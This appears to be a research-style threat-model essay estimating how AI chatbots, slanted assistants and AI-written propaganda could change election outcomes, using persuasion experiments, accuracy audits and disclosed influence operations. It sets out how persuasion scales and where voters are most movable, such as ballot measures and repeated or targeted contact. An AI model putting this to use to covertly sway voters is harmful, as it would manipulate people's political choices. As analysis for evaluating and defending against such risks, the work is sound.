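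The audits used different questions and standards, and the length of the answers can affect the results as much as their quality. If 2% of an assistant's statements are false, an answer with three statements has a 6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty has a 33% chance. An audit meant to inform a threat model should count only errors that could stop someone from voting or change whom they vote for.

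The IFPG results also varied greatly between assistants. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG had reached it partly through the developer connection. IFPG said its comparison with the web version had produced similar results.

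Pew's figures imply that 3% of adults ask a chatbot how to register or vote. If 5.9% of them get an answer that could mislead them, that is about 1,800 in every million adults. Many would discover the mistake in time, and the rest would affect the result only if they came disproportionately from one side. This could happen if an assistant made more mistakes in one language. Mundo Now reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found an average difference of 16% between performance in English and Spanish on some general election questions.

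Counting false statements does not capture omissions. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that assistants now avoid some of their earlier obvious mistakes but still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do. According to the States United Democracy Center (2026), assistants directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time in nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026.

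### What ordinary assistants do to opinions

Estimating e requires an experiment on people, even after the tilt in the answers has been measured. Choosing a fair comparison is hard because even an honest answer changes minds. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed policies from four earlier polls, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel as an active control group.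 The models had instructions to discuss the subject, not to argue for a side.

Individual opinions changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for questions on American politics, and by 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. It would be a serious mistake to treat these figures as persuasive effects, because they ignore direction. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average change is 1 and the net effect is 0. The figures also include random differences between one answer and the next, and the control group's change was not subtracted.

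Average opinion on each question tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the influence was broadly desirable. They may be right, but if informed discussion makes people favour a policy that one party supports, an assistant that imitates such discussion could still win that party votes. An evaluator using this threat model would have to decide whether to count those votes as harm.

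The six models did not differ overall in how they affected opinions, so using several assistants would not necessarily cancel a lean. Opinions also spread slightly further apart after the conversations, whereas in the polls they had moved closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may tell people what they want to hear. That explanation fits Princeton's result on memory, but the increase in spread was not significantly larger than the control group's.

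The questions limit what we can conclude from the study about elections. Of its 65 proposals, 34 were about chatbots and none were about candidates, and the team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed. Potter and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with chatbots may sway voters, but they tested models now several generations old.

The most reassuring evidence is about knowledge. In randomised trials described in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2,858 British people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups improved by almost exactly the same amount at judging which claims were true. A search engine is the right baseline because many voters would otherwise have used one. But the trials don't rule out that assistants shift voters towards one side, since two groups can learn the same number of true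 facts and still come to favour different candidates.

A deliberately slanted assistant could have a larger effect than these ordinary ones. In Wilkins's *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds*, David Rand, who worked on the candidate experiments, warns that companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale". The chatbots in those experiments argued openly for one side, so their effect is probably close to an upper limit for a single conversation with an assistant that has to look neutral.

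### Small effects on many people

In a state with a million adults, a campaign that starts conversations with 1% of them and wins over 1.5% of those people gains 150 votes, before any deductions. If 8% of adults consult the same slanted assistant, winning over only 0.19% of them gains as many votes. If only the 3% of adults who want voting suggestions count, the required share is 0.5%.

Experiments can't easily rule out effects that small. Detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points in a candidate's vote share with 80% probability takes about a million people per group. If earlier voting intentions explained 90% of the variation in people's answers, it would still take about 100,000 per group. A study the size of DeliberationBench could therefore find no effect on votes without ruling out one large enough to matter in a close race.

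The companies have enough users for such a trial, but they would have to give some voters a politically slanted assistant during an election. It would be better to keep auditing the assistants' answers. If an audit finds a slant, researchers can test a stronger version of it in a smaller experiment outside an election and estimate how the effect grows with the size of the slant.

### Can users protect themselves?

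Users of an assistant have more control than the audience of an advertisement. They choose the questions and can ask for the other side's case or consult other sources. Lisa Veldran, a retired council employee who spoke to NPR, had Gemini compare two candidates for governor in a table but didn't let it make the decision. Anthropic reports that most people's questions to Claude during the midterms were also requests for information. An assistant has few chances to influence someone who asks only where to vote.

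Comparing sources works less well if voters rely on the assistant to check claims from their other sources, as 71% of Pew's election users did. Some voters compare one chatbot with another. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that this is better than asking the same chatbot twice but that he had seen no evidence that it works. Many people also read AI answers without choosing to. According to a survey cited by Princeton CITP, 65% of Americans at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results.

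Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) reports that about half of those who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see items they think are inaccurate. But a third find it hard to tell what is true, and only 24% find it easy. Missing facts and unfavourable ordering are harder to spot than false statements. In DeliberationBench, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, including accuracy, but it changed their opinions about as much as the others did. Distrusting an assistant may therefore give little protection against its influence. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that voters who used an AI guide built on nonpartisan data rated it as unbiased, but it could still have been biased in ways they didn't notice.

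These defences are probably weakest in local contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters know less about these choices and have fewer news reports to check an answer against. Chatbots also moved opinion far more on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure than on the presidential candidates. An audit that covers only presidential and Senate races would miss the contests where a slanted assistant could most easily change the result.

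## Allowing for saturated audiences and opposing campaigns

In the vote formula, ten times as many conversations produce ten times as many votes. In practice, a growing campaign will talk to more and more people whose views it can barely shift any further, and its opponents will be campaigning too. The offset o accounts for opposition, but saturation has no term of its own and instead lowers e as an actor holds more conversations, switches to a better model or spends more money.

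People use "saturation" for four separate limits. Each shows up differently in data, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| Limit | How it shows in data | Consequence for the vote formula |
|---|---|---|
| People are already near the end of the scale | people who agree more at the start move less, but everyone covers a similar share of the distance left | e depends on where the audience starts |
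| Better models add little to a message | effects level off as models improve, while other changes still raise them | a more capable model has nearly the same e |
| Each repeat adds less | three contacts move people less than three times as far as one | c should count people, not conversations |
| Few persuadable voters are left | most people don't move, however much room they have | e falls as N grows |

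### Room left on the scale

Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can move only 5 points towards it. In the 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average shift of 9.4 scale points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. The opponents may have moved further simply because they had further to go. If they started at 25 on average and the whole sample at 55, the opponents would have covered 20% of the distance to 100 and the whole sample 21%. By that measure, opponents would have been about as persuadable as the sample as a whole.

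If 85% of a town already wants to keep its hospital open, even a perfect persuader could add only 15 percentage points of support. Researchers usually pick issues where this limit matters little so that they can see an effect, but a campaign has less choice of issue.

However, people who give the highest agreement rating can still change their behaviour. A supporter who answers 100 may stay at home on election day, and in the petition experiments most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

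### What a better model adds to a short message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how much persuasion improves as models grow, run in spring 2024, before most of the conversation experiments. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. They then randomly assigned 25,982 people to read a message by a model, a message by a human or nothing. Twenty-two of the models were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers gave them all the same further training. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of the time.

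A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 scale points. Doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger added about 2.9. Because each further point required a much bigger model, the gains soon became hard to detect. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

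If every doubling of model size brings the same gain, each extra parameter adds less, but this does not imply a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted curves that flatten out. The best-fitting one implied that a model ten times the size they assumed for the commercial models would gain less than 1 point, compared with 2.9 on the original line. These data suggest a ceiling but do not establish one, because the flatter curve was only slightly better at predicting the results of models left out of the fitting, with an average error of 1.40 against 1.47.

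The most likely reason for a ceiling is that the task was easy. The team scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on the subject and argued for the correct side. Larger models scored higher, and once the team controlled for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The two commercial models already had perfect scores, so a larger model could not score higher. The team considers this explanation tentative because it did not randomly assign the scores, and they may be a proxy for some other quality it did not measure.

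In later experiments with conversations, size still brought modest gains, but other changes had larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues projected that a hundredfold increase in training computation would add 3.2 scale points, about the same as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o compared earlier. In a conversation, a capable model can also answer objections and supply dozens of claims, whereas a 200-word message has room for only a few.

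Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasion to reach a limit eventually, as theories of communication suggest, but nobody has found that limit yet. A flat score on a test of short messages is a poor reason for evaluators to skip the conversation test when a new model appears.

### The tenth advertisement

Campaigns contact the same voters repeatedly, so the effect of one contact is a poor guide to the effect of fifty. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, measured the effect of one more advertisement during a campaign. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed a sample of Americans one or two current presidential advertisements, or an advertisement for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

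On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, about 1% of the scale's range. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could easily be zero.

If the effects of advertisements added up, ten of them would move votes by 7 percentage points. If each added half as much as the one before, their total effect would never exceed 1.4 points. To test which is closer to the truth, Coppock and colleagues compared battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, with the rest of the country. The advertisements' effect on opinion of the candidate differed by only 0.008 scale points between the two, and they suggest that an extra advertisement may work about as well on people who have already seen many.

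The results for votes are less clear. The effect on vote intention was 1.7 percentage points smaller in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0. This difference is not statistically significant, but it is more than twice the average effect, so the data are quite compatible with strong saturation. Battleground states also differ from other states in ways besides advertising. A better test would randomly assign people to different numbers of contacts, as in the experiment suggested earlier for slanted assistants, with one, four or twelve conversations.

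Persuasion may also have diminishing returns within a single chat. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the opinions of people whom GPT-5 persuaded moved most in the first few turns and then moved back slightly, so keeping a voter talking for an hour might gain very little.

### Running out of persuadable voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field studies with nine new experiments. The experiments randomly assigned voters to receive real campaign contact, such as letters, phone calls or visits, and then measured which candidate they supported. In general elections, the best estimate of the average effect on election day was zero. The best estimate for online and television advertising was also zero, though fewer studies had tested these.

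The nine new experiments, run with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016, are especially relevant to chatbots because they tested face-to-face conversation. They increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and nearly all of them found no effect on votes.

Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember. Most voters also agree with their party on any issue they have an opinion about, so a campaign can offer few facts that would push them towards the other side.

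Earlier in the year, contact often changed preferences when researchers measured them straight away, but those effects faded before the vote. The same tactics usually had no effect when campaigns used them close to election day. This complicates the earlier advice to hold conversations late. A chatbot campaign in the last week would lose less to forgetting, but its e might be much smaller to begin with. An evaluator should take e from an experiment held close to an election and be wary of one held in the spring.

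AI might change more votes than canvassers do, since it moved policy opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But if canvassers' average effect on votes is close to zero, twice that effect is also close to zero. To change many votes, AI would have to persuade people whom canvassers can't persuade at all, and no field experiment has tested whether it does.

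A small group of voters can also respond even when the average effect is zero. Working America ran experiments early in the election cycle to find such groups, then sent its canvassers to them. According to Kalla and Broockman, in one state's presidential race this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition. That is several times the 1 or 2 votes per 100 conversations estimated earlier for an AI in an American presidential election. The method was expensive and worked only in some elections. Cheap AI conversations might make the search affordable for more campaigns, which could matter more than any improvement in the AI's arguments.

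Voters also sometimes responded when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find people who would care about it.

Evidence from advertising suggests that persuadable groups are hard to spot. Coppock and colleagues found that independents responded no more than Democrats or Republicans. They conclude that the small average effects do not hide large differences, but this conclusion is less certain for votes than for opinions of the candidates. They estimate that the true effects on votes had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across experiments, so an occasional advertisement could move votes by 4 or 5 points.

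The paper also misreported one of its tests for such differences, the test of whether effects on votes varied between groups of people. It gave a p-value of 0.96, which looks like almost perfect agreement between the groups. An *Errata* note corrects this to 0.096, which is still not statistically significant but much closer.

Two other studies of real advertisements fit the general pattern. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 campaign tests that surveyed people straight after they watched an advertisement. The advertisements differed in effect by small amounts, though by enough to matter to a campaign with the money to show its best one widely. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment and used official election results to measure how digital advertisements, shown more than 1.1 million times, affected the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The effect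 was small, although they mention a 2018 study by Spenkuch and colleagues as an exception.

A campaign that finds the persuadable voters will normally talk to them first, so its early results will be better than its later ones. Suppose its first 10,000 conversations win over 2% of people, the next 10,000 win over 1% and the next 10,000 win over 0.5%. The campaign gains 350 votes, but multiplying the first result by three would have predicted 600.

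### When voters hear both sides

In most persuasion experiments, each participant hears only one side. This was true even when Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues had AI argue for both sides.

Older experiments on framing exposed people to both sides of an issue. A frame presents an issue in a way that draws attention to one consideration, such as describing a minimum wage as help for poor families or as a cost for small shops. Kalla and Broockman reviewed work by Druckman (2004) and by Chong and Druckman (2007), among others, and report that hearing competing frames limits and often eliminates their effects. Voters who have both considerations in mind rely on their own values or their party.

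These results may overstate how much two opposing chatbots would cancel each other out, because a frame mostly reminds people of what they already know, while a chatbot gives them new facts. Kalla and Broockman cite an experiment by Leeper and Slothuus (2015) in which new information changed people's attitudes but framing then had little further effect. If one side has better facts, a voter who hears both sides could still end up closer to that side.

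No published experiment seems to have had the same voters talk with a persuasive AI from each side and measured how much of each AI's effect remained. The debate studies described earlier come closest, but they mainly counted verdicts, which are a poor guide to changes of opinion.

An experiment could test whether the effects of opposing chatbots simply add or whether opposition makes both sides less convincing, as the framing research suggests. Four groups of people would talk with a chatbot for side A, a chatbot for side B, both in random order, or neither. The two chatbots should differ in strength, because both theories predict no net change if they are equally strong. Suppose A alone moves opinion 6 scale points towards its side and B alone moves it 2 points the other way. People who hear both would end up 4 points closer to A if the effects add, but close to where they started if opposition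 makes both sides less convincing. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, telling these results apart with 80% probability would take only about 220 people per group.

The distinction also matters when reading field experiments. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had no measurable effect, and they point out that the opponent's replies to each advertisement can't explain this result. They assigned individual voters at random, and an opponent who doesn't know the assignments can't direct its replies only at the voters who received the contact. Opposing messages therefore reached the treated and control groups alike.

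The reverse mistake is easier to make. Suppose two campaigns each run a field experiment and each finds that its canvassing wins 1% of the people it visits. Both results can be correct, but the election result doesn't change if the campaigns visit equal numbers of people. One side's experiment measures what that side would lose by stopping while the other carried on, not what would happen if both stopped, so an evaluator still has to estimate o separately.

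### Equal campaigns and exclusive access

The campaign in the first worked example held 10,000 conversations and was left with 200 votes after accounting for inattention and forgetting. The table shows how four kinds of opposition would change that total, assuming that human canvassers are 54% as persuasive as the AI (the ratio found for policy opinions in 2026) and that all other terms are the same for both sides.

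| Opposing campaign | Votes it wins back | Offset (o) | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, 10,000 conversations | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Canvassers, 10,000 conversations | 108 | 54% | 92 |
| Canvassers, 1,000 conversations | 11 | 5% | 189 |
| None | 0 | 0% | 200 |

In the first row, 400 people have changed their vote, but the result is the same as if nobody had. Neither campaign can safely stop, because stopping would give its opponent 200 votes. Campaigns may therefore spend heavily on AI even if it has no effect on who wins.

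Opposing campaigns may not cancel each other out, even if they use the same model. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2% of the people who opposed the two liberal policies into support, but only 11.8% of supporters into opposition. If half the public began on each side and each campaign used Claude on all of its opponents, the liberal side would gain 13.1 percentage points and lose 5.9, so the opposing campaign would offset 45% of the gain. This calculation rests on two issues and one group of paid participants, but it shows why o = 1 is not a safe assumption even in an evenly matched contest.

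A lasting monopoly on the best model seems less likely than it once did. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors might have exclusive access to the training methods that make models most persuasive. But they also found that a small open model could match a leading commercial one. Several companies also now sell models with similar persuasive effects.

Exclusive access to an audience is a more serious concern. The owner of a slanted assistant can reach its users in every political conversation they start, and no opponent can place a chatbot in those conversations. A rival campaign would first have to notice the slant, then approach all one million adults in the state to cancel even the small effect in the earlier example.

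Even here o is unlikely to be zero, because users also follow the news, see advertisements and talk to friends. It could also exceed 100%, because if journalists exposed the slant before the vote, the favoured candidate might lose more support than the assistant had won for them.

### Are less familiar contests easier to influence?

Nearly all the discouraging results come from general elections with well-known candidates. But voters know much less about a judge, a primary candidate or a ballot measure, so these contests may be far from saturated.

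The evidence mostly supports persuasive effects on ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman found meaningful effects in both primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, which they attribute to the absence of party labels. Lin and colleagues' chatbots likewise moved opinion much further on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure than on the presidential candidates.

Differences between policy issues also fit the objection, though less well. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, a 2024 preprint of the study of single messages, reported a relatively small effect for affirmative action and a much larger one for privatising veterans' healthcare. Americans have argued publicly about affirmative action for decades. But the team chose the issues for other reasons and did not vary familiarity, so some other difference between the issues could explain the result.

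The 2016 advertising experiments found the opposite for primaries. After the correction in the *Errata*, advertisements moved opinion of the candidate by 0.123 scale points more in the general election than in the primaries, with a standard error of 0.067. The difference could be due to chance, but the estimate makes a substantially larger effect in the primaries very unlikely.

It is still a weak test of the objection. Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump were famous before the first primary vote, and the sample represented all Americans, including people who would never vote in either party's primary. A primary removes the party label, but voters may still know the candidates well. A race can also be officially nonpartisan without hiding the candidates' politics, as in the Wisconsin court race, where voters could easily learn which candidate was the liberal.

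An evaluator should therefore check what voters already know before assuming a large e, whatever the official type of contest. A survey can measure how many people can name the candidates, say which party supports each side and describe one argument for each side.

A larger e doesn't by itself make a small contest easy to win, because a smaller electorate also provides fewer conversations. If a chatbot raises support for a ballot measure by 10 percentage points, which is within the range Chen and colleagues found for policies, and the other terms stay as before (c = 1%, f = 0.5, r = 0.4), the campaign gains 2 votes for every 10,000 voters. For a presidential candidate, with e at 1.5 percentage points, it would gain 0.3. The gain for the ballot measure is nearly seven times as large, but 2 votes in 10,000 would still decide only an extremely close result.

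If 8% of voters consult an assistant about the measure, the same effect would yield 16 votes per 10,000. That estimate is probably too high for an assistant that has to look neutral, but opposing campaigns might do little to reduce it. Some local measures have an organised campaign on only one side or none, whereas a well-known race attracts two funded campaigns and constant news coverage.

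## Checking the estimate against observed influence campaigns

The values in the vote formula come from surveys, a few field trials and many assumptions. Covert influence campaigns offer an outside check, because states and hired firms already use language models for political propaganda and investigators publish what they detect. Most of the detected material is articles, posts and comments, so the check is much better for the covert-accounts route than for campaign chatbots or slanted assistants.

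### Propaganda written by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) reports an experiment that Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran in December 2021. They compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and reduced each to a single claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each subject. Each of the 8,221 American participants rated four of the claims without reading about them, and the other two after reading an article about each.

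| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, better prompts and the best article on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points. That would be a very large value of e, but participants were rating an obscure factual claim right after reading an article that asserted it. The survey didn't measure how they would vote or how long their agreement lasted.

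GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda, which is the baseline for added risk. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the team removed the two articles that failed to make the intended claim. On this evidence, GPT-3 made propaganda cheaper to write without making each article more persuasive.

The 52.7% figure is weak evidence of an exception because it counts only the article that scored highest with participants on each subject, and some of those articles probably scored highest by luck. A propagandist would also need a survey to identify the top-scoring articles, since even campaign professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages work.

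Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another early experiment, by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89, against 0.92 for human-written ones). This doesn't show that anyone's political opinions changed.

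### A propaganda site that adopted AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian influence operation before and after it began using AI. The operation's website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news site. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. After that, it used GPT-3 to rewrite them with a political slant, and sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, which helped the researchers date the change.

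The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier period before the switch. Its articles also covered a wider range of topics. The average score on the team's measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55% increase, although the paper describes the later figure as almost twice the earlier one.

Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with their claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible whether the articles came from before or after the switch.

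This is good evidence that AI can help a propaganda outlet publish more without making its articles noticeably less persuasive. The cause of the increase is less certain, because the operators may have changed their staff or budget at the same time. The older articles came mostly from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, so the survey compared GPT-3's rewriting with other people's published work, not with what the operators would have written on their own.

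The study also does not show that the site changed its readers' opinions. The vote formula does not include the number of articles, so publishing 2.4 times as many adds votes only if more people read them. DC Weekly helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the story on social media. But Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, AI contributed only indirectly to the story's spread. The study did not measure whether the story changed anyone's opinion.

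### What AI companies have found

OpenAI rates the influence operations it catches on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation has spread. Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading further. Category 2 means activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked up the content. Category 3 means some signs that the content reached real audiences.

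The ratings below come from OpenAI and press accounts of its findings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use* covers the first batch, and Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT to generate* covers an operation aimed partly at the 2024 presidential election. OpenAI itself rated the tariff campaign, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute. The two highest ratings appear in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

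| Operation | Disclosed | Category | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | May 2024 | 2 or lower | little real engagement |
| Iranian fake news sites | August 2024 | 2 | few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts |
| China-linked campaign against US tariffs | June 2026 | 1 | little or no engagement on most posts |
| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | August 2026 | low end of 3 | few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
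| Iranian fake journalists | October 2026 | 4 | nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets |
| Russian fake think tank in Latin America | October 2026 | 5 | public comments by politicians in several countries |

The Russian operation doesn't support the conclusion that AI is making propaganda much more effective, even though the highest rating has risen from 2 to 5 in just over two years. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used AI to generate fake material, but this was a minority of the work. They got a politician's attention through an old-fashioned hoax, tricking schools in Peru into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a news report in Poland, a far-right member of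 the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

AI seems to have mattered more in the Iranian operation, which published articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that this would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. One of those outlets, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million Facebook followers. But according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, none of the outlets appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation. The operation's AI-written social media comments did much worse, typically getting fewer than 100 likes, views and replies, many of them from its own accounts.

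Domestic propagandists can struggle to find an audience too. Blog Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on AI-Generated Propaganda in the Philippines* describes AI-written comments on TikTok and Facebook that supported President Marcos. They attracted very few likes or replies, and OpenAI put the campaign in Category 2.

Other developers' reports don't suggest a breakthrough either. Google reported in May 2026 that influence operators used AI for research, writing and translation, but that none of these attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations, from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so we can't infer from them how common or successful such operations are. None of the influence operations in the report used Anthropic's most capable models,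 so the effect of those models in real campaigns remains largely untested.

### Does AI solve the problem of reaching people?

Much of the disagreement over whether the fear is exaggerated is about distribution. Propagandists could produce plenty of text before language models existed. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, argued that operators will struggle if they can't reach people in a credible way, according to Michigan Public (2024). He found that AI helped them write more and translate better but didn't solve this problem.

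The sceptics' best evidence is the many operations whose content almost nobody engaged with. Field experiments on ordinary campaigning also support their view. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact, even when it is direct, has no effect on votes in general elections. A covert account with a small audience and no reputation would probably do no better.

Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan argue in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main danger may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI content, even if each message is only modestly persuasive. A network of AI personas could repeat the same story until most people seemed to agree with it. Experiments that show each participant one article or one chatbot can't measure this effect. Goldstein and colleagues add that AI can express one narrative in many styles, so that the articles look like the work of independent people.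 They also expect propagandists to save money on writing and spend it on fake accounts and websites to help distribute their content.

The warning is plausible, because people tend to conform to what they think others believe. But the cases Hinds and colleagues cite show only that operators tried to influence people, not whether they succeeded. Researchers could test the idea by showing people a simulated social media feed in which the same three arguments against a policy come from 1, 5 or 50 accounts. If opinion moved much further with 50 accounts, apparent agreement would have an effect that tests of single messages don't measure.

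So far, the Iranian articles are the best evidence that AI can help with distribution, since editors at real outlets published some of them. OpenAI found that operations which placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor that used ChatGPT to write anti-American articles, which mainstream Latin American outlets published. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another network that used invented personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. Sceptics therefore seem right about most networks of fake accounts caught so far, but they may be underestimating how much AI helps propagandists reach people through established outlets and influencers.

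### The 2024 and 2026 American elections

The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2024 ran fake news sites for both conservatives and progressives. Nimmo said it "didn't look like it got engagement from either" side. This is reassuring about that operation, but it is not evidence about operators who used other companies' models that year.

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the* (2026) covers the November 2026 midterms more broadly. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but their efforts appeared minimal overall and didn't surge around election day. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, despite heavy spending on openly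 AI-made advertisements for Republicans.

The vote formula would also have predicted no visible effect. Suppose each of the 100 Iranian articles reached 5,000 different American voters, which is probably generous for small outlets, and changed votes by 0.7 percentage points, the average effect of a presidential advertisement in the 2016 experiments. That would give 3,500 votes before discounts. Applying the field discount of 0.5 and retention of 0.4 used earlier leaves 700 votes, spread across the whole country. Even this is too high, because the articles appeared over more than a year and most were about relations with Iran rather than the midterms. The absence of a visible effect is consistent with both the formula and an effect of zero.

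### Why a quiet election reveals so little

Nobody can observe how an election would have turned out without the influence campaign. Suppose the polls show two candidates level, one wins by 2 percentage points, and polls typically miss the margin by 3 points. Nobody could tell whether a covert campaign had moved the margin by 0.1 points. Even a randomised trial would need a very large sample to detect an effect that small. In a landslide, a much larger shift might not change the winner.

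A quiet election is still useful evidence against very large effects. Suppose that before the midterms an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that covert AI propaganda would shift the margin by 5 points, and that a shift of that size would have a 20% chance of going unnoticed. If nobody notices anything unusual, the analyst should lower the 20% to about 5%:

**(0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.048**

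A shift of 0.1 points might have a 99% chance of going unnoticed. The same calculation then lowers the analyst's 20% only to 19.8%.

Investigators also find some operations because the operators are careless. Some operators caught in 2024 had accidentally posted text that revealed their use of AI, and the Russians exposed in October 2026 gave themselves away partly by asking ChatGPT to write up their work. A more careful group could run an open model on its own computers, leaving no record with an AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may also use different models for different tasks. Each developer then sees only part of the operation.

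Even operations that investigators catch can run for a long time first. The Iranian fake journalists published articles for about 15 months before OpenAI exposed them. If detection took that long again, an operation that began just before the midterms might not be exposed until 2028. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that people targeted by such operations also have a reason to keep quiet about being targeted.

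Defences may have prevented some harm, but they are changing too. The American government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and the federal centre that tracked foreign influence has closed. AI companies and Meta have set up election units, but Meta and other social media companies have reduced their safety teams. If safeguards kept the midterms quiet, that quiet is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

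### Why counting posts and accounts reveals little about harm

Large numbers of posts are equally poor evidence that an operation worked. In early October 2026, Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, targeted elections in the United States, Israel and France. Alethea, a threat intelligence firm, counted more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X, boosted by over 1,000 automated accounts. If two real people saw each post, all the posts together would get about as many views as one article with 300,000 readers. Many of those views might also come from the same people, or from people who couldn't vote in any of the three elections.

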